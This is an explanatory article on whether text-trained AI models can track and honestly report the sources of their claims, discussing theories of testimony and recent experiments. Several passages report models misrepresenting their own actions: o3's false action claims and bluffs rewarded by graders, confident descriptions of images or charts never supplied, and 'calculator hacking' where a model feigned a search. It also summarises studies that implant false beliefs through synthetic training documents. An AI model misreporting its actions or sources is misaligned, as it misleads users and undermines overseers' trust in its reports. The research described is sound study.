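# Do text-trained AI models accurately say which of their knowledge is secondhand?

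## What does it mean for a model's knowledge to be secondhand?

Knowledge is secondhand when it rests on someone else's word. Somebody earlier in the chain must have known it in another way, for instance by looking or measuring. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and nearly everything they state about the world goes back to text that people wrote. What a model states about mountains, for example, comes from people who climbed them or read about them. Philosophers use the word testimony for what someone learns by being told, in speech or writing, rather than by perceiving it or working it out, and they disagree on whether a model's training text counts.

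People also have a lot of secondhand knowledge, such as their date of birth, which they know only from others. A careful speaker can still say which things she saw for herself and which she heard from others. We can ask the same of a language model, because some of its answers rest on an image it received, a calculation it did, a check it ran or something the user told it, rather than on training text. A source report is a model's statement, explicit or implied, of where a claim came from, such as "the image shows", "I ran the code" or "according to".

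### Weights, context and tools

A model's stored knowledge lies in its weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. After enough text, the model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody programmed that fact into it.

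*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models whose data and code are public at every stage. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled sources, including academic PDFs converted to plain text. The data mix in *OPEN-1B* (2026) has about 450 billion tokens. Roughly 80% of them come from the web, and most of the rest are program code and mathematical writing.

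Commercial developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also mentions material from users, human trainers and researchers. Synthetic data makes the chain of testimony longer, because one model learns from another that learned from people.

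Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. This stage adds some knowledge, but much of its effect is on how the model answers, including how it talks about its sources.

The weights normally stay fixed while someone uses the model, but the context changes. The context is everything the model has received or written in the current conversation, including the user's messages, pasted documents, images, the model's own earlier replies and the results of tools. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a web search or a calculator. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. "I searched for this" is therefore true only if the software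 ran a search.

Text-trained models learned mainly from text, but most current ones also take images. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists image input and tool use for every current Claude model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page advertises that the model can read detailed images and PDFs. The question of secondhand knowledge applies to models with and without image input, but a model that takes images has one more source to distinguish from the others.

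Whether knowledge is secondhand is a separate question from whether it comes from the model's weights or its context. A web page that a search brings into the context is still secondhand, and so is whatever the user types. A photo in the context is closer to perception, and a calculation written out step by step is something the model worked out itself. To report its sources accurately, a model may therefore have to state both where it got a claim and whether the claim was someone else's word, something closer to perception, or its own reasoning.

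### Having the distinction, tracking a source, reporting it

Three abilities are easy to confuse. The first is understanding how sources differ in general, which includes being able to explain how an eyewitness differs from someone repeating hearsay, or to sort claims that need observation from those that need arithmetic. The second is tracking, which means connecting a particular claim in a conversation with the source it came from. The third is reporting, which means telling the user what that source is.

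People can have some of these abilities without the others. A woman may understand what hearsay is but be unable to recall whether she saw an accident or heard about it from her brother. Or she may remember exactly and tell the police something else. A model can also have some of these abilities without the others. It can learn the distinction between firsthand and secondhand knowledge very well from the courtroom transcripts, newspaper corrections and advice on citing references in its training text, but none of that text records how the model will produce its next answer.

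An experiment in *MIRAGE* (2026) is relevant to whether a model that has the distinction also applies it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received questions about images without the images. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also acknowledged that there was no image and told the model to guess. Accuracy fell when the model was told to guess, and on medical benchmarks, accuracy without that instruction was at least as high in every category of question. *MIRAGE* interprets this as a hint that the model has two modes of operation, one of which picks up on hidden patterns in the questions. The instruction to guess could also simply make the model put less effort into its answer. Under either explanation, a sentence about the missing image changed the model's behavior, even though the image was missing in both conditions.

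A model can also track its sources correctly but report them falsely. OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, and gives the example of its earlier model o3, which sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken. OpenAI names reinforcement learning with a fallible grader as one cause, because a successful bluff earns a high reward. A false source report does not by itself show whether tracking or reporting failed.

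A model can report its sources accurately without tracking them. If it replied "from my training data" whenever someone asked about its sources, it would be right much of the time. A useful test therefore needs cases in which the correct report varies while the question stays the same. Source reports also differ from statements of confidence. A model's "90% sure" may match how often it is right without indicating where the claim came from.

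### Four claims and their sources

Four ordinary claims show what an accurate report requires. Each can be true even when the report of its source is false.

| Claim | Accurate source report | False source report for the same true claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters high. | "I have this from my training data." | "I just looked this up", when no search ran |
| Durian has a strong smell that many people compare to rotten onions. | "People who have smelled it describe it this way." | "When I smelled one, it reminded me of onions." |
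| 48 × 37 = 1,776 | "I worked it out above", or "the calculator returned this", depending on what happened | "I ran the code", when no code ran |
| The photo the user mentions shows a dog on a beach. | "The image shows a dog on a beach" if an image arrived; otherwise "No image arrived, but you told me it was of your dog on the beach." | "The image shows a dog on a beach", when no image arrived |

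The height of the tower is secondhand in the plainest sense, since people measured it and others copied the figure. The height changed in 2022, when a new antenna raised it from 324 meters to 330, so older pages give the old figure. A reader who knows that the model's figure comes from training might check whether it is current, but one who thinks the model has just consulted the official site has no reason to.

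A claim is perception-dependent if someone must at some point have seen, heard, smelled, tasted or felt something to establish it. A description of how a durian smells is one example, and image input does not help a model establish it. If a chatbot takes only text and images, the statement "I have smelled a durian" is false in every conversation, and a user can recognize the error without checking any logs.

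The multiplication, 48 × 37, is different because its answer doesn't depend on anyone's observations. The model may have seen the product in its training text. It may also produce the number directly, write out 48 × 30 = 1,440 and 48 × 7 = 336 and add them, or use a calculator. The answer is 1,776 in each case, but an accurate report depends on which method the model used, so no single phrase is accurate in every case. A user who relies on "I ran the code" assumes the answer was checked. If it wasn't, the user had less reason to trust the answer than they thought, even though it was correct.

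In the photo example, whether the model's knowledge is secondhand depends on whether a file arrived. Suppose the user writes "here is my dog on the beach" and the upload fails. The model can still build a description from that sentence and its own guesses, and the description will be true if the dog really is standing on sand. Researchers use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that was never supplied.

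*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes an explanation for mirages. Each training example has an image, a question and an answer. Where the question largely gives the answer away, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind will not separate the two. Every example also includes an image, so nothing teaches the model what to do without one. The explanation assumes that the model fills the gap with images its training data make likely, and so describes the most likely image for the question. The premise about absent images does not hold for every model. While training gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 release, OpenAI deliberately removed content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

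### How anyone can check a source report

Researchers can check a model's source report by controlling what the model receives, reading logs of its actions, or examining its internals. These methods are better than asking the model again, which only produces another source report.

The simplest way for experimenters to control a model's sources is to remove one altogether. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. Graders classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, against 9% for gpt-5-thinking. In a similar test with broken browsing tools, the figures were 61% and 11%. Nobody has to work out what the model relied on in these tests, because it can't base a description of a chart on one it wasn't given.

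It is harder to tell which source a model used when two sources are present and agree. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes this problem for images. The experimenter runs the model twice on the same question, once with the image and once without, and compares the responses. If they match, the model may have ignored the image when it had it, or it may have used the image and reached an answer it could have guessed anyway. The output from the run with the image does not show which happened, so the comparison is only a proxy for whether the model used the image.

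One remedy is to give the model a context that contradicts the knowledge in its weights. In an example from *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), the context gives a color as purple while the weights support green, so the color the model names indicates which source it used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such conflicts mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves contradictions. Its method extensively tests what the weights already hold, then builds pairs of examples in which the model has only one source available, either the context or the weights. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the common case where a document repeats what the model already learned in training.

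Few people control a model's weights, and users of most commercial models cannot inspect the training text. Ettinger and colleagues released their training text, so researchers can trace an output to training data that may have influenced it.

Logs can be used to check a model's claims about its actions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The record of what the model sent to the tool reveals this, but the reply alone would not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists calculator hacking among the deceptive behaviors it tracks. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found it in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic, while their simulation had predicted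 fewer than 2. A grader model that could see GPT-5.4's reasoning counted the cases, so the rate's accuracy depends on the grader's. Logs can show that a model didn't search when it said it did, but they don't record when it recalls a fact from its weights.

Looking inside the model is the newest of these methods and comes closest to the tracking itself. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (*Context or Knowledge*, 2026) gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. The researchers then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The models answered "Paris" with either a supporting or an irrelevant document, but reported the document as the source in the first case and their own knowledge in the second.

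To find out what the report depended on, the researchers edited the model's cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for each token it has processed and uses to write the next one. Once the models had answered, removing or replacing the document's part of the cache changed none of the reports, even though the models could quote the replacement document. The researchers then copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run into another with an identically worded question and answer, and every report changed to match the run the state came from. So when asked about their source, these models drew on something left over from producing the answer rather than consulting the document again, which is at least the kind of thing that tracking would need.

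Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that the reports were accurate. They kept only runs in which the report already matched the one they expected. The models also had "Paris" in their weights before any document mentioned it, so "from the document" may only mean that a supporting document was there, even if the answer came from memory. Another result suggests that the reports have some connection to the source a model actually uses. When the researchers pushed the cached state in the same direction while the two smaller models were still answering, between 51% and 85% of answers switched from one source to the other, against the instructions in the prompt.

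*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) measures whether a model's internal state differs between documents that were in its pretraining data and documents that were not. A difference on average does not show which source the model used for any one answer, because the model may take the answer from its context even when the document was also in its pretraining data. To identify the source of a single answer, researchers need examples whose true source they already know, and those have to come from runs in which they controlled what the model received.

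## Is what a model learns from text testimony?

Much of the text in a training corpus is testimony in the ordinary sense, because somebody wrote it to inform other people. Philosophers disagree about whether a model learns from it the way a hearer learns from a speaker. Their theories set conditions for both parties, and a training run meets only some of them. The hearer may need reasons to trust the speaker, for example, and the speaker may need to know what they assert. The answer affects whether a model can accurately say "people have told me that durian smells of onions." This would be an overstatement if the writers' text only shaped the model's outputs.

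### Does a hearer need reasons for trust?

David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that we trust witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. He saw no other connection between testimony and truth, so he thought our trust should depend on how reliable such reports have been. In his view, witnesses deserve suspicion when they contradict one another, are few, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. A report also deserves less trust when it describes something unlike anything we have experienced. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly" because nothing in his experience resembled frost, although the accounts were true.

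Philosophers now call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, it requires the hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not themselves ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning an unanswered reason to think the report false or unlikely. A newspaper's correction, for example, is a defeater for the article it corrects.

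Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764, in an *Inquiry* that forms part of *The Philosophy of Reid*. He argued that people have an inborn tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity. As evidence, he noted that small children believe almost everything they are told and learn suspicion later. If belief in testimony came from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them, and small children would believe nobody. Reid added that most people could not find reasons for believing "the thousandth part" of what they hear. On the modern version of his view, non-reductionism, a hearer may believe a speaker unless a defeater, such as evidence that the speaker is unreliable, turns up.

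C. A. J. Coady (1992) raised two objections to the idea that we learn from experience that people are generally truthful. Someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, either comes back to Alice or never stops. Checking reports directly against the facts would require a person to confirm a great many claims about history, medicine and biology, which nobody has time to do. Some philosophers conclude that since we plainly learn from testimony, we must have a right to trust speakers without confirmation. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), agreed that we learn from testimony but rejected the claim that hearers generally can't confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. On her approach, a hearer needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion, but doesn't have to show that people in general tell the truth.

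A model that learns only from text is not much like the hearer in either theory. In pretraining, every text adjusts the weights whatever its author's record, so the model does not assess witnesses as Hume's hearer does. This resembles the credulity of Reid's child, except that what a model learns from a sentence depends on the text around it. A model whose training data includes a thousand posts from a flat-earth forum learns to predict posts on such forums, but it may still answer a geography question correctly.

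Coady was writing about people, but his objections fit such a model even better. A person can check a weather report by looking out of the window, but the model can only compare it with other reports, and a thousand pages that copied one figure are no better evidence than the page they copied. Post-training with checkable answers is an exception. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing a program that passes its tests, the feedback comes from running the program rather than from anyone's word. Training on code and arithmetic can therefore include something like the experience Hume had in mind, but training gives the model no such experience of how durian smells.

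### Does anyone in the chain have to know?

Many philosophers hold that testimony can pass knowledge on but cannot create it. They compare it with memory, since nobody can remember a fact they never knew. In "Second-Hand Knowledge" (2006), Fricker argued that a hearer who learns something by trusting a speaker knows it only if the speaker knows it. If the speaker learned it from someone else, that person must know it too, and so on back to somebody with firsthand knowledge.

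This requirement excludes some true claims. Suppose a blogger invents a statistic, it appears on a thousand other pages, and it happens to be right. On Fricker's account, nobody who trusted those pages knows the statistic, and neither does a model that learned it from them. Those pages may look no different from pages that repeat a real measurement. Through synthetic training data, a claim that no person ever established could also spread from model to model.

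Jennifer Lackey (2008) questions whether a speaker must know something to pass on knowledge of it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a creationist teacher named Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She tells her fourth graders in a biology lesson that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the children come to know it. Stella does not know it, because knowing something requires believing it. If Lackey is right, a speaker's statements have to be reliable, but the speaker needn't believe them.

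Stella's case still meets part of Fricker's requirement, because the biologists behind the textbooks did know. In another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours, but unusually, they don't. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the parking lot and later tells her friend Fred. She has good reason to distrust her eyes, so arguably she does not know that there was a badger. Fred has never heard of the eye drops and has reason to trust her, and Lackey argues that he does know. If so, Fred's knowledge comes from a chain in which nobody before him knew. Persia did see the badger, though, and a perception-dependent claim requires at least that someone perceived what it describes.

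Like Stella, a model can pass on a true claim about human evolution, whether or not it believes anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. One requires a true belief that is consistent with the model's other beliefs. Another requires a justification, which might come from tracing the answer to training data. The 100 philosophers and computer scientists surveyed for the paper disagreed about when a model can be said to know something. If Lackey is right, users can learn from a model even if that question stays open. But Stella could also tell her pupils that the claim comes from a textbook and that she doesn't believe it. She can track the source of a claim without having the knowledge herself, and it is not obvious that a model can.

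Tyler Burge's account of testimony, content preservation, belongs to a family of views on which the hearer's belief inherits whatever evidence justifies the speaker's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them. If a friend standing at a taco truck tells you it is busy, your belief rests on your friend's view of the line. On this view, a model's figure for the height of the Eiffel Tower could rest on a surveyor's measurement, although the model has never measured anything.

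Nick Leonard (2018) objected to the view that a listener inherits a speaker's evidence. In his example, two detectives each tell you that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph acted alone, and the other that Seth did, but neither names the thief. You can reasonably believe that there was one thief. But if you had inherited both sets of evidence, they would conflict and no longer support that belief. This problem is especially relevant to models, which learn claims repeated by thousands of writers who may often have had incompatible reasons for them.

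### Telling a model something or only influencing it

All these accounts assume that somebody told the hearer something. *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) distinguishes telling someone something from merely causing them to believe it. For the belief to come from being told, the hearer has to take the speaker to be asserting something and form the belief on that basis. Suppose a man says in a hoarse voice that he has a cold, and his daughter believes it because of the hoarseness. His speech caused her belief, but she would have formed the same belief if he had said something unrelated in the same voice.

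Pretraining doesn't require a model to represent text as something a person asserted. The model is trained to predict the text in the same way whether it comes from a surveyor's report, a novel or a spreadsheet. Distinguishing authors and genres does improve prediction, because a novelist and a surveyor continue their sentences differently, so a model may come to represent some text as assertion. Even then, it might learn what the text says without relying on that representation.

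A document in the context is a better candidate for testimony than pretraining text is. The model has access to the whole document, often including the author's name, and can attribute a claim to it, as in "the report gives a figure of 330 meters". So a sentence that merely influences a model in pretraining could come close to telling it something when a user pastes it into a conversation.

Some philosophers set a stricter condition. They hold the assurance view, that a speaker who tells you something gives you in particular a kind of guarantee that it is true. Hardly any author of training text meant to guarantee anything to a language model. But one objection suggests that the guarantee may not matter much. In one example, Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend guaranteed nothing to Evelyn, yet she seems to have as much reason to believe it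 as you do. A model in training is at best an eavesdropper like Evelyn, but unlike the model, she knows whose voice she heard.

### Artifacts of testimony without its standing

Brett Reynolds argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The artifacts are the reports, corrections and citations that people produced while informing one another. Standing belongs to the hearer who trusts under shared norms and the speaker who takes responsibility, and in Reynolds's view a text-trained model is neither.

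The argument depends on how errors get corrected. Reynolds calls an output answerable to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. A laboratory that reports "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" can use its calibrated instrument, logs and reference standards to find out if the figure is wrong. A text-only model that writes the same sentence because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports has no way to find out. The sentence means the same in both cases and could be true in both.

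Text-only models still benefit from earlier corrections, because people have checked many of their own claims against the facts and the training text includes the corrected versions. Where the effects of those corrections survive in the model, Reynolds calls its outputs derivatively answerable. Live answerability requires a current way for a new discrepancy to affect the output, such as a search or a measurement. Without one, the outputs of a model that finished training before 2022 could not reflect the Eiffel Tower's increase in height. Being shaped by text is not enough to make a model's outputs answerable, because propagandists also revise their work to suit an audience or a party line, and a model can inherit those revisions just as well.

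Reynolds predicts that training preserves general patterns more consistently than the particulars people use to check a claim, such as who made it, its exact wording and any defeaters. This is plausible given how pretraining works. The layout of a reference list appears very often in training text, while the names on one obscure article may appear together only once or twice. A model can therefore write a correctly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. Similarly, a defeater such as a retraction may appear only in one short notice, while many other pages repeat the retracted finding. If the prediction is right, access to search should help especially with these errors, and less with tasks that need a new measurement.

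Reynolds reports no experiment on this prediction and accepts that particular names and strings can survive training. Any test would have to account for frequency, because models learn rare facts of every kind less well. A model may invent a reference only because the real article rarely appeared in its training text. To rule this out, researchers would need sources that appear in the training text as often as the claims they support. If a model still retained the claims better than the sources, that would be evidence that models have particular trouble retaining where claims came from.

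### Conclusions that no text states

A model trained on text may also learn things that nobody asserted. Suppose one page mentions that a village's only ferry stopped running in 1961, and another that its first bridge opened in 1964. A reader of both can conclude that the village had neither for about three years, even if neither author knew it. That conclusion is not testimony, because nobody stated it. The reader inferred it from secondhand premises, and a model that combines the two pages does the same.

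Othello-GPT provides some evidence that training can produce this kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues (2023) trained the model to predict legal moves from sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Reynolds reports that the model developed an internal representation of the state of the board, and that its predictions changed when the researchers altered that representation. Reynolds calls this the strongest case for learning hidden structure from sequences, but points out how favorable the conditions were. Othello has fixed rules, and the sequence of moves completely determines the board, but ordinary prose leaves out much of what it is about. Othello-GPT also learned from game records rather than sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how often language models combine separate documents into new conclusions.

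Text can also be evidence without being testimony. English speakers say "strong tea" rather than "powerful tea". A few language guides point this out, but a model can learn it from the many pages on which people write "strong tea", much as the daughter learned about her father's cold from his voice. The model has something close to firsthand access to facts about how people write, because the text it learns from is an example of that writing. It would be misleading for the model to say "people have told me" about such facts.

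Even when a model infers a perception-dependent claim instead of reading it, the claim still relies on other people's experience. A model might work out from a list of durian's sulfur compounds that the fruit smells of onions, even if no text in its training data said so. But it could do that only because somebody had once smelled such compounds and described them.

### Is the model's own answer testimony?

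When a model answers a user, it has the speaker's role. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions behind the common view that machines cannot testify: a testifier must intend to inform, and others must be able to hold it responsible and to trust it. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by pointing out that machines can disappoint us but cannot betray us as people can. Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can learn from them. Lackey's definition of testimony covers communication that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, which would seem to include what chatbots say, but she separately restricts testimony to persons.

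Freiman and Miller had earlier asked whether artificial entities can assert anything, and introduced the term "quasi-testimony" for what machines produce. They argued that machines could not understand puns or cynicism and missed small errors that a person would notice at once. Current chatbots have made much of that comparison out of date, but the three assumptions do not depend on it, because a model could explain every pun correctly and still have no intentions.

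Freiman's *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024) rejects both of the usual categories, instruments and testimony, because theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators rather than sentences, and theories of testimony presuppose a human speaker. Freiman later proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". It must be propositional, meaning it can be true or false. The hearer must experience it as similar to a human's testimony, and no other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI in social epistemology, contrasts such revisions of the concept with the more cautious option of modeling AIs as testifiers, which lets philosophers use theories of testimony to study chatbots without changing what "testimony" means.

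Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users argue with chatbots, accept their retractions and get frustrated when they are evasive. People don't treat thermometers this way, and Petruzella concludes that in ordinary conversation they already treat AI output as testimony. But this doesn't show that they are right to. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, hold that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding or intentions if it reliably tracks the truth. Their view is in line with reliabilism, the theory that justification comes from reliable processes, and it makes it less important whether the outputs count as testimony.

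The label still affects how much trust a user should start with. Reid thought hearers may believe speakers by default, but he also thought people naturally tend to tell the truth. A model's tendencies come from its training, and training on human ratings can reward an answer for sounding convincing. A user who agrees with Reid about people can therefore still ask for Hume's kind of evidence about a model, a record of how often its statements turned out to be correct.

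This applies to source reports in particular, since they are statements about the model itself. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in which training shapes what a system outputs about its inner states, so the output may reflect the training rather than the states. A model could likewise learn to write "I don't have access to real-time information" and continue to write it after a developer adds a search tool. The developer can check this claim by looking at which tools the model had, whereas claims about consciousness are very hard to check from outside.

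### What an accurate source report would contain

Theories of testimony concern when a hearer may believe something, and none was meant as a set of rules for chatbots. But each theory makes different information important, and a source report could supply that information. The examples below apply each theory to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is 330 meters high, made by a model that answers from its weights.

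| Account | What the report should supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Reasons to trust the figure | "This figure is probably widespread in my training text, but the pages may have copied one another." |
| Reid | Any known reason for doubt | "Some older pages give 324 meters." |
| Fricker | That someone else found out firsthand | "People measured it, and I learned the figure from text." |
| Burge | The evidence behind the original claim | "The figure comes from a measurement made after the new antenna went up." |
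| Lackey | How reliable the model's statements of this kind are | "My answers about famous buildings are usually right." |
| Reynolds | Whether anything current could correct the figure | "This is from training, and I haven't checked whether it has changed." |

Lackey's row comes close to a statement of confidence, which some would count as testimony in its own right. The other rows differ in how much the model must have retained about this particular claim. A model needs only to know how people generally find out a building's height to state that people measured the tower. It must have retained a defeater to mention the older figure, and Reynolds expects training to preserve defeaters less well. Burge's row requires the history of this one figure, and a model that has lost that history can easily produce a plausible substitute.

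When a model draws a conclusion from several texts, it reports its sources accurately if it describes the premises as secondhand and the inference as its own. For "strong tea", it would accurately cite how people write rather than what they have said about the phrase. On any of these accounts, the model could accurately say of the tower's height, "I learned this from text that people wrote", even if nobody told it anything. "According to the tower's official site" is a stronger claim. A model that hasn't looked up the figure can make that claim reliably only if training preserved a link between the figure and the site.

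## Does training keep a record of where a fact came from?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so the model learns to link a fact to its source only where the link helps it predict the text.

### What the training loss rewards

In pretraining, the training program adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token given the preceding text. If *p* is 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and if *p* is 50%, it is about 0.7.

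In an invented example, three training documents give 1887 as the year the lighthouse at Tarrow Point opened. One is the county's register of historic buildings, and another is a newspaper feature by a reporter who consulted the register. The third is a forum post by someone who makes up stories about lighthouses and happened to pick the right year.

In each document, the loss at the year depends only on the probability the model gave to "1887", and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The adjustments from all three documents add up in the same weights, much as a bank balance combines deposits without listing them. The finished model may complete "The Tarrow Point lighthouse opened in" correctly, but nothing in the calculation required it to keep the register's contribution separate from the forum post's.

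The comparison with a bank balance isn't exact, because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including the register's layout and the post's slang. If the forum post had given the year as 1850, the model could have lowered its loss by learning to predict 1850 in such posts and 1887 in registers. When all three documents agree, the type of document barely helps predict the year, so training does little to teach the model to link the two.

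Training rewards a model for naming a source when the name is part of the text to predict. Suppose a local historian writes, "The lighthouse opened in 1887 (County Register)." To predict the words in parentheses, the model has to recall the source from the fact. The register's own page doesn't train this, because the register's name comes before the fact. The order matters because models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse. Thousands of pages may name a famous finding's source after stating the finding, but perhaps none does so for the lighthouse's opening date.

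### What survives of a source

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), Prato, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can at least tell how many of their training documents cover a topic. They generated diaries for between 1,000 and 64,000 invented people, with one to eight entries each, and made every entry a separate training document. They then asked models with up to about 3 billion weights to recall all of a person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, while larger models that had trained on enough diaries learned to produce the right number.

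This ability falls short of a record of sources. Each entry's heading gave its number, which helped the models count, and the researchers had trained the models on the same task with other diarists. The entries also differed in content, whereas the three lighthouse documents repeat one fact. The experiment doesn't show that a model could tell whether three writers confirmed a claim independently or two copied it from the third, which Hume's hearer would want to know.

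A model might also learn more from a reliable source without keeping any record of the source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings. The training text included definitions of these strings (for example, that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra) and questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags but no questions, and it answered questions about the new strings somewhat better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

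The researchers also looked for the tag in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the tag from the activations. The probe failed when the tag had come before the string in the definition, and succeeded when it had come after. This fits the reversal curse, since a question supplies the string, and only definitions with the tag after the string had trained the model to get from the string to the tag. In the standard order, with the tag first, the source affected how much the model learned but left no trace that the probe could find, though a more complex probe might have found one.

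*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that accept images as input encode how credible news outlets are, in a way that correlates with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. But a model could learn that an outlet has a good reputation without linking the outlet to any particular fact.

Labeling training documents as false has little effect on whether a model believes the plausible claims in them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 billion weights on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that supported a false claim. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was fake and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A longer notice that pointed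 out the false parts did no better on plausible claims. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognized that they were false.

Documents that attributed their claims to real, well-known institutions, to fictional ones, or to none led to about the same level of belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this changed much more of the text than swapping the institutions' names did.

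These results seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose models did learn more from a reliable source. The training loss may explain the difference. Their tags predicted whether a definition would agree with other training text, so a model could lower its loss by treating the tags differently. The notices in the false documents did not predict such agreement. The text below them always supported the false claim, and the model still had to predict that text. Neither team tested this explanation.

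Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did work, an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. After training on conversations with this instruction, the model no longer stated the claims as facts once the instruction was removed. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers.

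Reynolds expected training to preserve defeaters poorly. The notices were defeaters, and they appeared at the top of every document that made the claim, so rarity can't explain their weak effect. But the team measured whether the model believed the claim, not whether it could recall the notice, so the result only partly supports Reynolds's prediction.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found that correcting models did not undo everything they had learned from false documents. A correction could have done so if the models had kept a link between each document and everything they learned from it. After training on the false documents, eight models gave the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time. Further training on truthful text restored the correct answer but did not correct the decisions that depended on it. Models trained on false social media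 posts about bushfires also kept stating that people had been arrested for arson, even when they no longer gave the posts' inflated number of arrests.

Training does leave some record of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with a billion weights on six sets of invented names, one set after another. A probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After extra training, the model could also report when it had learned a name, with about 80% accuracy on names left out of that extra training. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, the names in that set moved to the "most recent" end of the order. If a model was trained on the register first and the forum post last, its record for the lighthouse might therefore mainly reflect the post, and it would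 not show who wrote either document.

### Training a model to cite what it learned from

If ordinary text gives a model too little practice at recalling where a fact came from, developers can add more. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a model of 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 documents of facts about invented people, such as where each person studied or worked, and gave every document an identifier. They trained the model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier, and tested it on the other half.

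The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once in a document, at the beginning or the end. With the identifier at the end, it could still answer the questions. The researchers suggest that it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document rather than with individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked better. The model then answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. The software restricted the model to identifiers that existed.

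Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The team also tried putting the identifier once at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This harmed the model's general ability less and still gave reasonable citations, but it made every answer longer.

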